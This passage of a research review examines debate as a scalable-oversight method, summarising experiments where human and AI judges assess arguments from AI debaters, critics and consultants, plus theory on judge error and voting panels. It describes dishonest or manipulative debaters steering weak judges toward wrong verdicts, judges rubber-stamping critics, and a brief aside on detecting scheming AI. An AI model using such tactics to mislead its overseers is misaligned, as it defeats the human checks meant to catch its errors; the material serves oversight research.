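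In the drug example, 60 of the 90 studies were in favour. If μ gives each study equal weight and ε is 10%, Bob can change nine results, which leaves 51 in favour, and Alice still wins. But in the charity's ledger, even an ε of 1% lets Bob change ten of the 1,024 receipts, and changing one is enough to make a correct total look false. As in prover-estimator debate, an honest debater can therefore lose when defending a true claim that depends on every detail.

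Bob also has to specify his rule before the debate, but there are far too many possible questions for him to list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Cliff decides whether to reject each question that comes up, and is then reset so that earlier questions cannot affect later answers. Sampling questions from μ shows whether Cliff rejects too many, and this takes little human time because Cliff answers the samples. But Cliff has to anticipate every relevant human error before the debate begins, and Irving does not know how to build up the rule gradually instead.

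Choosing μ is a more serious difficulty. It could be the range of questions that people normally face. People might rarely be wrong about these, but trained debaters could steer many debates to the few kinds of question that people get wrong, just as a dishonest Bob could steer the ledger dispute to a misread receipt. Alternatively, μ could be the set of questions that trained debaters put to people. Developers can observe these, but people may get far more than a fraction ε of them wrong.

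In a reply to Irving, the researcher Wei Dai pointed out that a broad μ also gives Bob too much power. The 90 drug studies are a tiny share of all the questions people face, so Bob could replace every answer about them and defeat any claim about the drug. Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest ε that still allows useful progress, which may be smaller than people's real error rate.

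### Where the argument needs independence

The assumption about ε allows people's errors to be correlated, even all in the same direction, as long as they affect few enough questions. Shared errors are a bigger problem for methods that use majority votes or repeated questions. Doubly-efficient debate, including the version that Holland and colleagues analyse, relies on independent answers to the same question. If most people share a misconception, asking more people measures how common it is more precisely but doesn't correct the majority's answer.

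Irving's assumption requires judges' errors to be independent of the debaters. H is a fixed function of the question, so people must give the same range of answers however the debate reached that question and whoever argued about it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people don't do this, since judges gave different verdicts on the same suspects when one debater's speeches changed. The theory could treat each wording as a separate question, but then μ would have to cover wordings too, and debaters could search for wordings that mislead people.

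People can also go wrong when they combine several judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that an AI system is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). If the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds, ten independent papers lower it to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers are therefore worthless, the remaining risk is about 5%, even if people judged every paper correctly. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, no existing oversight protocol, including debate, handles such correlations well.

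### Remedies

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and people who said they knew the manipulation in their debate sided with the manipulated debater just as often. Among people who read manipulated debates, 30% correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. They had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers, but were no more accurate. They may also have called a debater biased because they had already rejected its case. Nearly half of the people who read a debate without manipulation also reported bias, so teaching judges to look for manipulation might make them distrust honest debaters.

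These judges rated their own experience, which is not the same as training with feedback. The practised judges in studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues did much better on other material, but neither study compared them with an untrained group. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts that careful selection, training and better interfaces will not be enough for the hardest questions, on which experts disagree.

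Citing research on courtroom judges, Liu and colleagues suggest that a checklist could make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies before choosing a winner. They did not test this. In the closest test, Recchia and colleagues gave some participants a list of questions, which did not help. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The model being overseen had written the questions, and experts thought only 39% of the questions attached to wrong answers would point a non-expert in a useful direction. A list from an independent expert might work better.

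*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter checklist. A person accepts an answer only if it passes every check, and each check has a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If a false claim has a 30% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it passes all three 2.7% of the time. If the checks tend to miss the same errors, it could pass all three up to 30% of the time.

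Judges might also do better if a checklist directed them to the most telling evidence. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who based their verdict on physical evidence chose the right suspect, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of those 16 had focused on the colonel's pockets instead of the heel marks. But people chose their own reasons, so the difference does not show that a checklist would help. Across all four stories, those who relied on physical evidence still sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time.

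Another option is to act only on confident verdicts and send the rest for further review. This would have worked well for Khan and colleagues, whose judges were usually right when confident. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who gave one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to side with the manipulated debater (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues' judges had more practice and could rely on verified quotations, which may explain why their confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Developers therefore need to test any confidence threshold on debaters who are trying to mislead. Using a threshold in training would also give debaters an incentive to make judges feel sure.

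Hiding a debater's style would reduce the influence of wording. The best evidence is that AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of the systems' messages. The limit also removed about two-thirds of the systems' factual claims, so the result does not separate the effect of style from that of content. Most debate experiments already limit the number of words. A neutral model could go further and rewrite both sides' speeches in plain prose, but the judge would have to trust that model to preserve the meaning. Rewriting might remove jargon, but any fallacy would remain unless the model changed the argument.

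## When does debate improve an AI judge's verdict?

With an AI model as the judge, researchers can run far more debates than people have time to read and choose how much weaker the judge is than the debaters. The experiments in this section use models as they are, without training them on the verdicts. They address whether debate still helps a judge who can already see all the evidence, a question the human studies left open.

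### Hidden and visible evidence

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of two-choice questions, using about five million calls to AI models. For three sets, the debaters could read and quote from an article that the judge could not see. Five sets had no hidden text and covered topics such as arithmetic, formal logic, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The last set combined text with images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

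Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question when the consultant was assigned its answer. When the article was hidden, debate also beat the unaided judge, except when Gemma 7B was the judge. Khan and colleagues got similar results. Their AI judges were right about hidden stories in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, and 48% of the time without help. However, every judge in the 2024 experiments did best when it could read the article, so the debates passed on only part of the missing information.

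When no text was hidden from the judge, debate lost most of its advantage over the unaided judge. GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better alone. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Debate might therefore help only judges between these extremes. The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested in 2026 showed a similar pattern. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but made Claude Sonnet 4 and several open-source models less accurate.

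Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use it. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer. Extra rounds would not obviously fix either problem, and cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy.

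### When the AI chooses its side

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy by selecting the consultancies in which the consultant had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. For open debate, they tracked the debater defending its own choice, while its opponent was assigned the other answer. The AI's choice was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

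Judges agreed with the AI's choice more often in open consultancy than in open debate. This made them slightly more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on the questions with hidden articles. An AI that is right 88% of the time gives about seven right answers for each wrong one. If debate lowers the judge's accuracy by one percentage point when the AI is right, it has to raise accuracy by more than seven points when the AI is wrong to keep overall accuracy the same.

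Even where open debate was no more accurate overall, Kenton and colleagues see an advantage for it in training, where accepting wrong answers does the most harm.

### A first attempt with free choice on both sides

In open debate, the opponent still has to disagree. In experiments published in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako removed this requirement for debates on programming problems and visual puzzles. In one version, two proposers each wrote an answer and argued for it, and the judge could accept both, one or neither. In another, one proposer faced a critic.

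Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, equally well in four and better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed answers usually did at least as well as those who read a debate. Debate did worst when two GPT-5-mini proposers both wrote faulty programs. The judge, GPT-5-nano, was right in 11% of these debates, compared with 62% of the matching consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako thought that two confident opponents answering each other's objections led the judge to assume that at least one must be right.

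Elasky and colleagues later gave a different explanation, which was that the wording of some problems didn't match the tests used to grade the programs. One problem in the collection asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked both wrong. An automated review flagged issues of some kind in 57% of the original collection's tasks. The February study used a partly cleaned version, so it is hard to tell how much of its negative result came from credulous judges and how much from faulty tests.

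### Five pairs of models

For their main study, published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with more dependable answers: 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and produce the exact result for a new grid. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer.

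The critic, a copy of the proposer's model, explained why it agreed or disagreed with the answer. Each side then made two more speeches. The instructions described the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic agreed. The baseline was open consultancy with the same answers.

The table shows differences in macro-F1, in percentage points. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers. The critic's lead, calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues published, is the critic's score minus the score of a judge who saw only the proposed answer.

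| Debaters | Judge | Task | Critic's lead | Gain from debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 19 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 12 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −6 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 1 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

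Debate helped three pairs and made no detectable difference to the other two. Where it helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. For Gemini, accepted wrong answers fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate, while rejected correct answers stayed below 1%. The extra computation does not appear to explain the gain. In a preliminary test with the two Qwen pairs, adding a second consultant made no significant difference to one and lowered the other's score by 5.6 points.

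Measuring the gain in macro-F1 inflates it somewhat. In a comment on a later post about these experiments, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject in more equal numbers, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied with the gains in plain accuracy, which were 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 points for the three pairs. These are smaller than the macro-F1 gains but still substantial.

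### What the judge needs from the critic

Elasky and colleagues propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of taking it on trust. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone isn't enough.

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The task is to build a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total, where a node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program ruled out only totals below 3. A judge without a critic worked through the examples in the problem, found no mistake and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried the program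 with three nodes and a required total of 3, saw that it built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge missed a similar opportunity. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic pointed out this input and gave the correct output. The judge incorrectly replied that the program treated 0 as a special case, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

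Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model review a sample of correct verdicts and decide whether the judge had done its own checking. In the three pairs that gained, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the debate verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of the consultancy verdicts reviewed but only 31% of the debate verdicts, and Qwen3-4B in 67% of the consultancy verdicts and 53% of the debate verdicts. No one checked the Claude model's ratings, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

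Elasky and colleagues tested the condition about the critic's lead in a follow-up experiment that narrowed that lead. They kept the debates by Qwen3.5-122B but replaced the judge with a copy of the same model. They also tried a simpler prompt that left out the original instructions to distrust the proposer and work through an example.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
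| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Better judging raised the consultancy scores but hardly changed the debate scores. About half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the judge worse in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair, so the gains in the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points. The critic's own score was about 0.86, so debate brought the judge nearly to the critic's level in all four versions.

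### Checking or copying

A judge could match the critic's performance without checking anything, by repeating the critic's verdict. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported evidence of this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Qwen3.5-35B had appeared to check nearly every verdict, but its recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, and hard questions would also lower the judge's recall, so the drop does not measure how much the judge copied. But it weakens the case for the condition about checking, which rests on what judges appeared to do when they were right.

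The June results also added competition mathematics, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs, bringing the total to five successes out of eight. Debate did clearly better than showing the judge only the proposed answer in four cases. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 in mathematics consultancies, 0.746 in debates and 0.750 when it saw the answer alone. The proposer's speeches defending its answer had lowered the judge's score, and adding a critic only brought it back to roughly where it was without any speeches.

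More argument after the critic's first message did not help either. In the three successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. Including those speeches nearly tripled the cost of judging a programming problem with Qwen3.5-122B, from $0.021 to $0.059. Later speeches may matter more in training. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that an extra rebuttal helped when they weakened the judge, but not with their standard judge.

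Elasky and colleagues call their account of the critic's lead a hypothesis because five pairs are too few to establish it. In the May study, the three pairs that gained had the three largest leads, but this would happen one time in ten even if leads and gains were unrelated. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether meeting just one would be enough. Debaters and judges always came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistake, so a critic from another company might have a larger lead.

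### Resolving a disagreement instead of winning it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that the contest itself causes part of the trouble. Debaters who have to defend fixed positions cannot admit that the other side is right, which leaves a weak judge to settle a dispute between two experts. Their alternative borrows from human mediation and works as follows:

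1. Two AI consultants answer a multiple-choice question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's reasoning and lists every specific point of conflict, such as a different number or an unstated assumption.
3. For each point, each consultant says whether its own argument or the other's is stronger, or whether neither is convincing.
4. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning and rates its confidence.
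5. The consultants repeat steps 2 to 4 until they agree, or for at most five turns.
6. The judge reads their final positions. It can confirm or reject a shared answer, or choose between two answers if they still disagree.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level questions where two consultants disagreed and one was right. The consultant pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the consultants.

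| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two debaters' answers at random would have been right half the time. Always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have worked slightly better than resolution, although a user might not know in advance which consultant was stronger.

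Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each consultant was right about half the time. Resolution beat debate in 11 of the 12 combinations and was right 59% of the time on average, so the discussions tended to move towards the truth. But for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on *Humanity's Last Exam*, the hardest set, accuracy fell to about 35%, which means the consultants usually settled on the wrong answer.

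The judge contributed very little. The consultants reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in each set, and the judge accepted the shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. A simplified version of Jiang and colleagues' analysis shows when this is an advantage. Let R be the share of questions on which the consultants agree on the right answer, W the share on which they agree on the wrong one, and D the share on which they still disagree. Let q be the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. If the judge always accepts a shared answer, then

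accuracy with resolution = R + qD

accuracy with debate = q

Since R + W + D = 1, resolution is better when R / (R + W) is greater than q, meaning that the consultants' agreements are right more often than the judge would be in a debate. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, those agreements were right about 57% of the time. At that rate, resolution would help a judge who picks the right side in 50% of debates but hurt one who does so in 65%.

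The results for judges of different strengths fit this pattern. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for this pair and ranked the judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. Resolution did better than debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Each average covers only three sets of questions, so it is uncertain exactly how strong a judge must be for debate to work better.

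Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that resolution also depends on consultants who are trying to find the truth, but think a dishonest model would threaten debate and resolution about equally. That may be too favourable to resolution, because an opponent in a debate keeps objecting, whereas a consultant can be talked out of a correct answer. Of GPT-4o's recorded changes of answer, 36% were from right to wrong and 50% from wrong to right. When a consultant switches to the wrong answer, the judge sees two experts in agreement and has little reason to look further.

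### Two explanations for the mixed results

Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that debate fails when the critic knows no more than the judge, while Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that it fails because debaters are trying to win. The studies so far do not separate these explanations, because the critics who helped were also free to agree. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 said that this sounded less like adversarial debate than "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with some extra help.

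Some evidence suggests that the contest between debaters is not the only cause of poor results. Khan and colleagues' debaters had fixed positions and still helped AI judges a great deal, although those judges could not read the text. In February, Elasky and Nakasako's debaters chose their own positions and mostly did not help. Poor results with fixed positions may also reflect how developers trained the debaters. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that ended mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy programming questions.

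The critic's knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either. Jiang and colleagues used the same consultants and judges in both methods, yet accuracy differed by 13 points. But the two explanations may be connected. When a critic is free to agree, its decision to object is evidence that something is wrong, and a judge can use that evidence without understanding the objection. If the critic has to object on every question, the judge loses this evidence and has to assess the arguments, which weak judges do badly. Fixed positions could therefore make debate less useful by hiding what the critic believes, even if the arguments do no harm.

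An experiment could separately vary the critic's knowledge and its freedom to choose a position. The critic would be either clearly better than the judge at classifying answers or no better, as measured beforehand on other questions, and it would either choose its position or have to object. All conditions would use the same judge and the same proposed answers, and would include both questions on which the models agree and questions on which they differ.

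| | Critic may agree | Critic must object |
|---|---|---|
| Critic better than the judge | Both explanations predict a gain | A gain if the critic's knowledge is what matters; little or none if the contest does the harm |
| Critic no better | No gain if the critic's knowledge is what matters; perhaps some if cooperation helps by itself | Neither predicts a gain |

Adding two more groups of judges would show why any difference arose. One group would see a critic's forced objection together with its private opinion of the answer. If that restored the gain, the fixed position had removed it by hiding the critic's opinion. The other group would see the critic's verdict without its reasons. If they did as well as judges who read the full critique, the critique's arguments added nothing, and a developer could use the critic's verdict directly.

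## Can AI models replace human judges, singly or in panels?

Most experiments with AI judges score them against an answer key without having people judge the same debates, so a developer can't tell how much accuracy would be lost by replacing people with a model. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that people were 12 percentage points more accurate than AI models when judging debates about stories the judges couldn't read. People also did better in every other format. But debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about 28 points. The AI judges were models available in early 2024, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence about current models.

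### The same debates for people and models

In 2026, Carro and colleagues made the comparison with newer models. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement, and linked each pair to a broader belief. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it only paid for exploratory research into such flights. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to accept the false statement.

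Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater pointed out that Concorde had begun carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from, and the judges could not check their claims.

The human judges were 507 people from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. Each person first chose between two broad beliefs about the topic, and about half chose the right one. They then chose between the two specific statements. After a debate or a consultancy, they chose between specific statements again. In this second round, one group judged a related statement that the debaters had not discussed, such as whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial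 supersonic flight or a test flight.

| Format | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

Only the first rise in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.028). In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Accuracy rose most among people who began with the wrong broad belief, from 20% to 44%, compared with 62% to 70% among the others. Consultancy led more people to switch, but about as many switched to the wrong answer (18) as to the right one (16). It also raised people's confidence more than debate did, without improving their accuracy.

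The gain from debate is real but modest. The group started below 50% because the false statements were plausible, and with only 92 people, its final score of 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the results on related questions as a sign that people carried over what they had learned, since the two debate groups finished less than a point apart. This is weak evidence because the uncertainty on the difference runs from about −15 to +13 points, and the second group did not do significantly better than chance either.

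Among people who had judged a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts. Liu and colleagues found no such link between confidence and accuracy with their detective stories, where the debaters used deliberate manipulation.

### AI judges started with more right answers

Carro and colleagues then showed the debates to eight AI models. The table gives the results for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

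| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3* |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8* |

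\* Statistically significant.

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describes how judgments changed during debate, but in the final scores only Gemma-3-4B did worse than people. The models' training data probably covered Concorde, so they could answer most of the questions correctly before the debate began. A developer choosing a judge for these 100 questions would do better with any of the five commercial models than with one of these people, but that advantage would disappear on a question that no model's training data covered.

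The different starting points also distort the comparison of gains. GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 15% to 10%, so debate removed over a third of its errors. The people's error rate fell from 59% to 42%, a smaller proportional reduction.

Claude Sonnet 4 shows the problem most clearly. About 10% of both Claude's and people's right answers became wrong after the debate, but Claude lost more right answers because it started with twice as many. It also corrected only 18% of its wrong answers, while people corrected 35% of theirs. If people had started at Claude's 85% and switched answers at their own rates, they would have fallen to about 81%. If Claude had started at people's 41% and switched at its own rates, it would have risen to about 47%. These estimates are rough, because the questions that a well-informed judge gets wrong are unlikely to be typical. They suggest that people benefited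 more from the debates than Claude did, but by much less than the 23-point difference in the table.

The three small open models favored whichever argument they read first, a bias that Claude Sonnet 4 did not show. Carro and colleagues showed every debate twice, once with the true side's argument first and once with it second. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Most of the three models' losses in accuracy therefore came from this bias. Presenting both orders exposes it, and a developer could discard the verdicts that change with the order.

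### Judges told what to believe

To give models and people more equal starting points, Carro and colleagues wrote a broad belief into the models' instructions. The belief was true for half the judges and false for the other half. About half of the models' answers were right at the start of these debates.

| Judge | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
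| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Across both halves combined, debate significantly helped GPT-4o (by 7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 10). Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved closer to whatever they had been told to believe, whether or not it was correct. When the models could use their own knowledge, GPT-5.2 had been the only one that debate clearly helped, so the instructions can reverse a result.

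It is hard to know what this measures, because GPT-5.2 was asked to play someone who mistakenly believes that supersonic aircraft don't exist, which is different from holding that belief. Carro and colleagues told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. A model that keeps the false answer may be following the first instruction rather than misjudging the arguments. Rahman and colleagues gave their AI judges similar personas, and those judges did much better than people, which is another sign that the wording of the role matters a great deal.

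The researchers also tried changing the open models' internal activations to resemble those of a persona, such as a physicist or someone afraid of flying. No method of supplying a belief led to a significant gain from debate. A fairer way to equalise the starting points is to ask about things the models cannot know. Khan and colleagues did this with hidden stories, and their AI judges learned as much from debate as people did. Carro and colleagues likewise suggest that the results differ because debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

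Their debaters may also have known too little that the judges didn't already know. Claude Opus 4.5 was only moderately ahead of the commercial judges, and Elasky and colleagues had found no gain when the critic was no better than the judge at recognising right answers. Under either explanation, these results do not show that AI models are worse than people at weighing arguments.

### What a vote can add

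If one AI judge is not reliable enough, a developer can ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of three judges is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 70%, this gives 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4%. Seven such judges reach 87.4%, and a large enough panel is almost always right. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. But if each judge is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy, as with Liu and colleagues' hardest detective story.

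The theorem fails if the judges tend to be wrong about the same questions. A common measure of this is the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always right or wrong together. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, predict a panel's accuracy by letting the chance of a right verdict vary from question to question. On each question, that chance is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where

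s = 1/ρ − 1

The distribution has mean p. When ρ is close to 1, almost all the draws are near 0 or 1, so on a given question either nearly all the judges are right or nearly all are wrong. For judges who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation of errors | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| 0.2 | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| 0.4 | 72.2% | 73.3% |
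| 0.6 | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

Even a mild correlation of 0.2 between judges removes more than half the benefit of using seven. At 0.6, going from three judges to seven adds less than half a point.

### Voting and discussion among people

After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate and judged it separately. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). When the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%, the latter being the highest final accuracy that any method achieved with human judges.

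Voting added about 4 points to what a single judge achieved after a debate, roughly as much as the formula predicts for independent judges, so the rise of 19 points overstates its effect. The groups came from three experiments in which 324 people judged debates. Individually, they were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% afterwards, a rise of 10 points. Because individual accuracy was just below half before the debate and above half afterwards, taking a majority lowered the first score and raised the second. The extra benefit of counting confidence amounts to two groups out of 72.

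Discussion did not improve human judges' accuracy in another experiment. After the debate, 127people gave a verdict and then discussed it for three to ten minutes in online rooms of two to four, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A developer who relied on people's confidence would therefore have been worse off after the discussion.

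### One person and two models

Carro and colleagues also put 105 people in rooms with two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed one model to hold the true broad belief and the other to hold the false one. Nobody told the participants who they were talking to.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
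| Models given the true belief | 83.7% | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Models given the false belief | 22.1% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

The people's small gains could be due to chance. The models lost most of what they had gained from the debate, and in both groups more of them switched to the wrong answer during the discussion than to the right one. People who began with a false belief ended up right 42% of the time, much more often than models told to hold one. The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, whatever their accuracy, while people's confidence rose with their accuracy.

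This was a test of conversation, and the design guaranteed that the person would hear a case for each side. A mixed panel could work differently if its members voted without talking. The two models gave the same answer in only about a third of the rooms, so the person would have cast the deciding vote in the other two-thirds. If the models usually agreed, the person would rarely do so.

### Panels of AI judges

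The study's remaining panels had three or seven AI judges. In each panel, a majority of one (two of three judges, or four of seven) held either the true belief or the false one. Half the panels began with a false majority, so the design would produce accuracy close to 50% if the judges just kept to their instructions.

In most of the panels, every judge was Claude Sonnet 4. Panels of three such judges voted correctly 50.5% of the time before reading a debate and 53.8% after, while panels of seven went from 52.5% to 56.3%. Neither increase was statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two panel sizes.

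Discussion tended to make these identical panels less accurate, especially when the judges had to agree. Under that rule, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion (p = 0.022). Most of the decline came from panels where the majority had been right, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Some of this loss comes from the scoring, since the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. Even so, 54% of judges in the minority changed their answer when they had to agree, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Without that rule, the figures were 25% and 8%.

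In the panels of three that did not have to agree, minority judges with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief accepted it 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this difference could count against the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it is not statistically significant and may also reflect how strongly each model held to its role.

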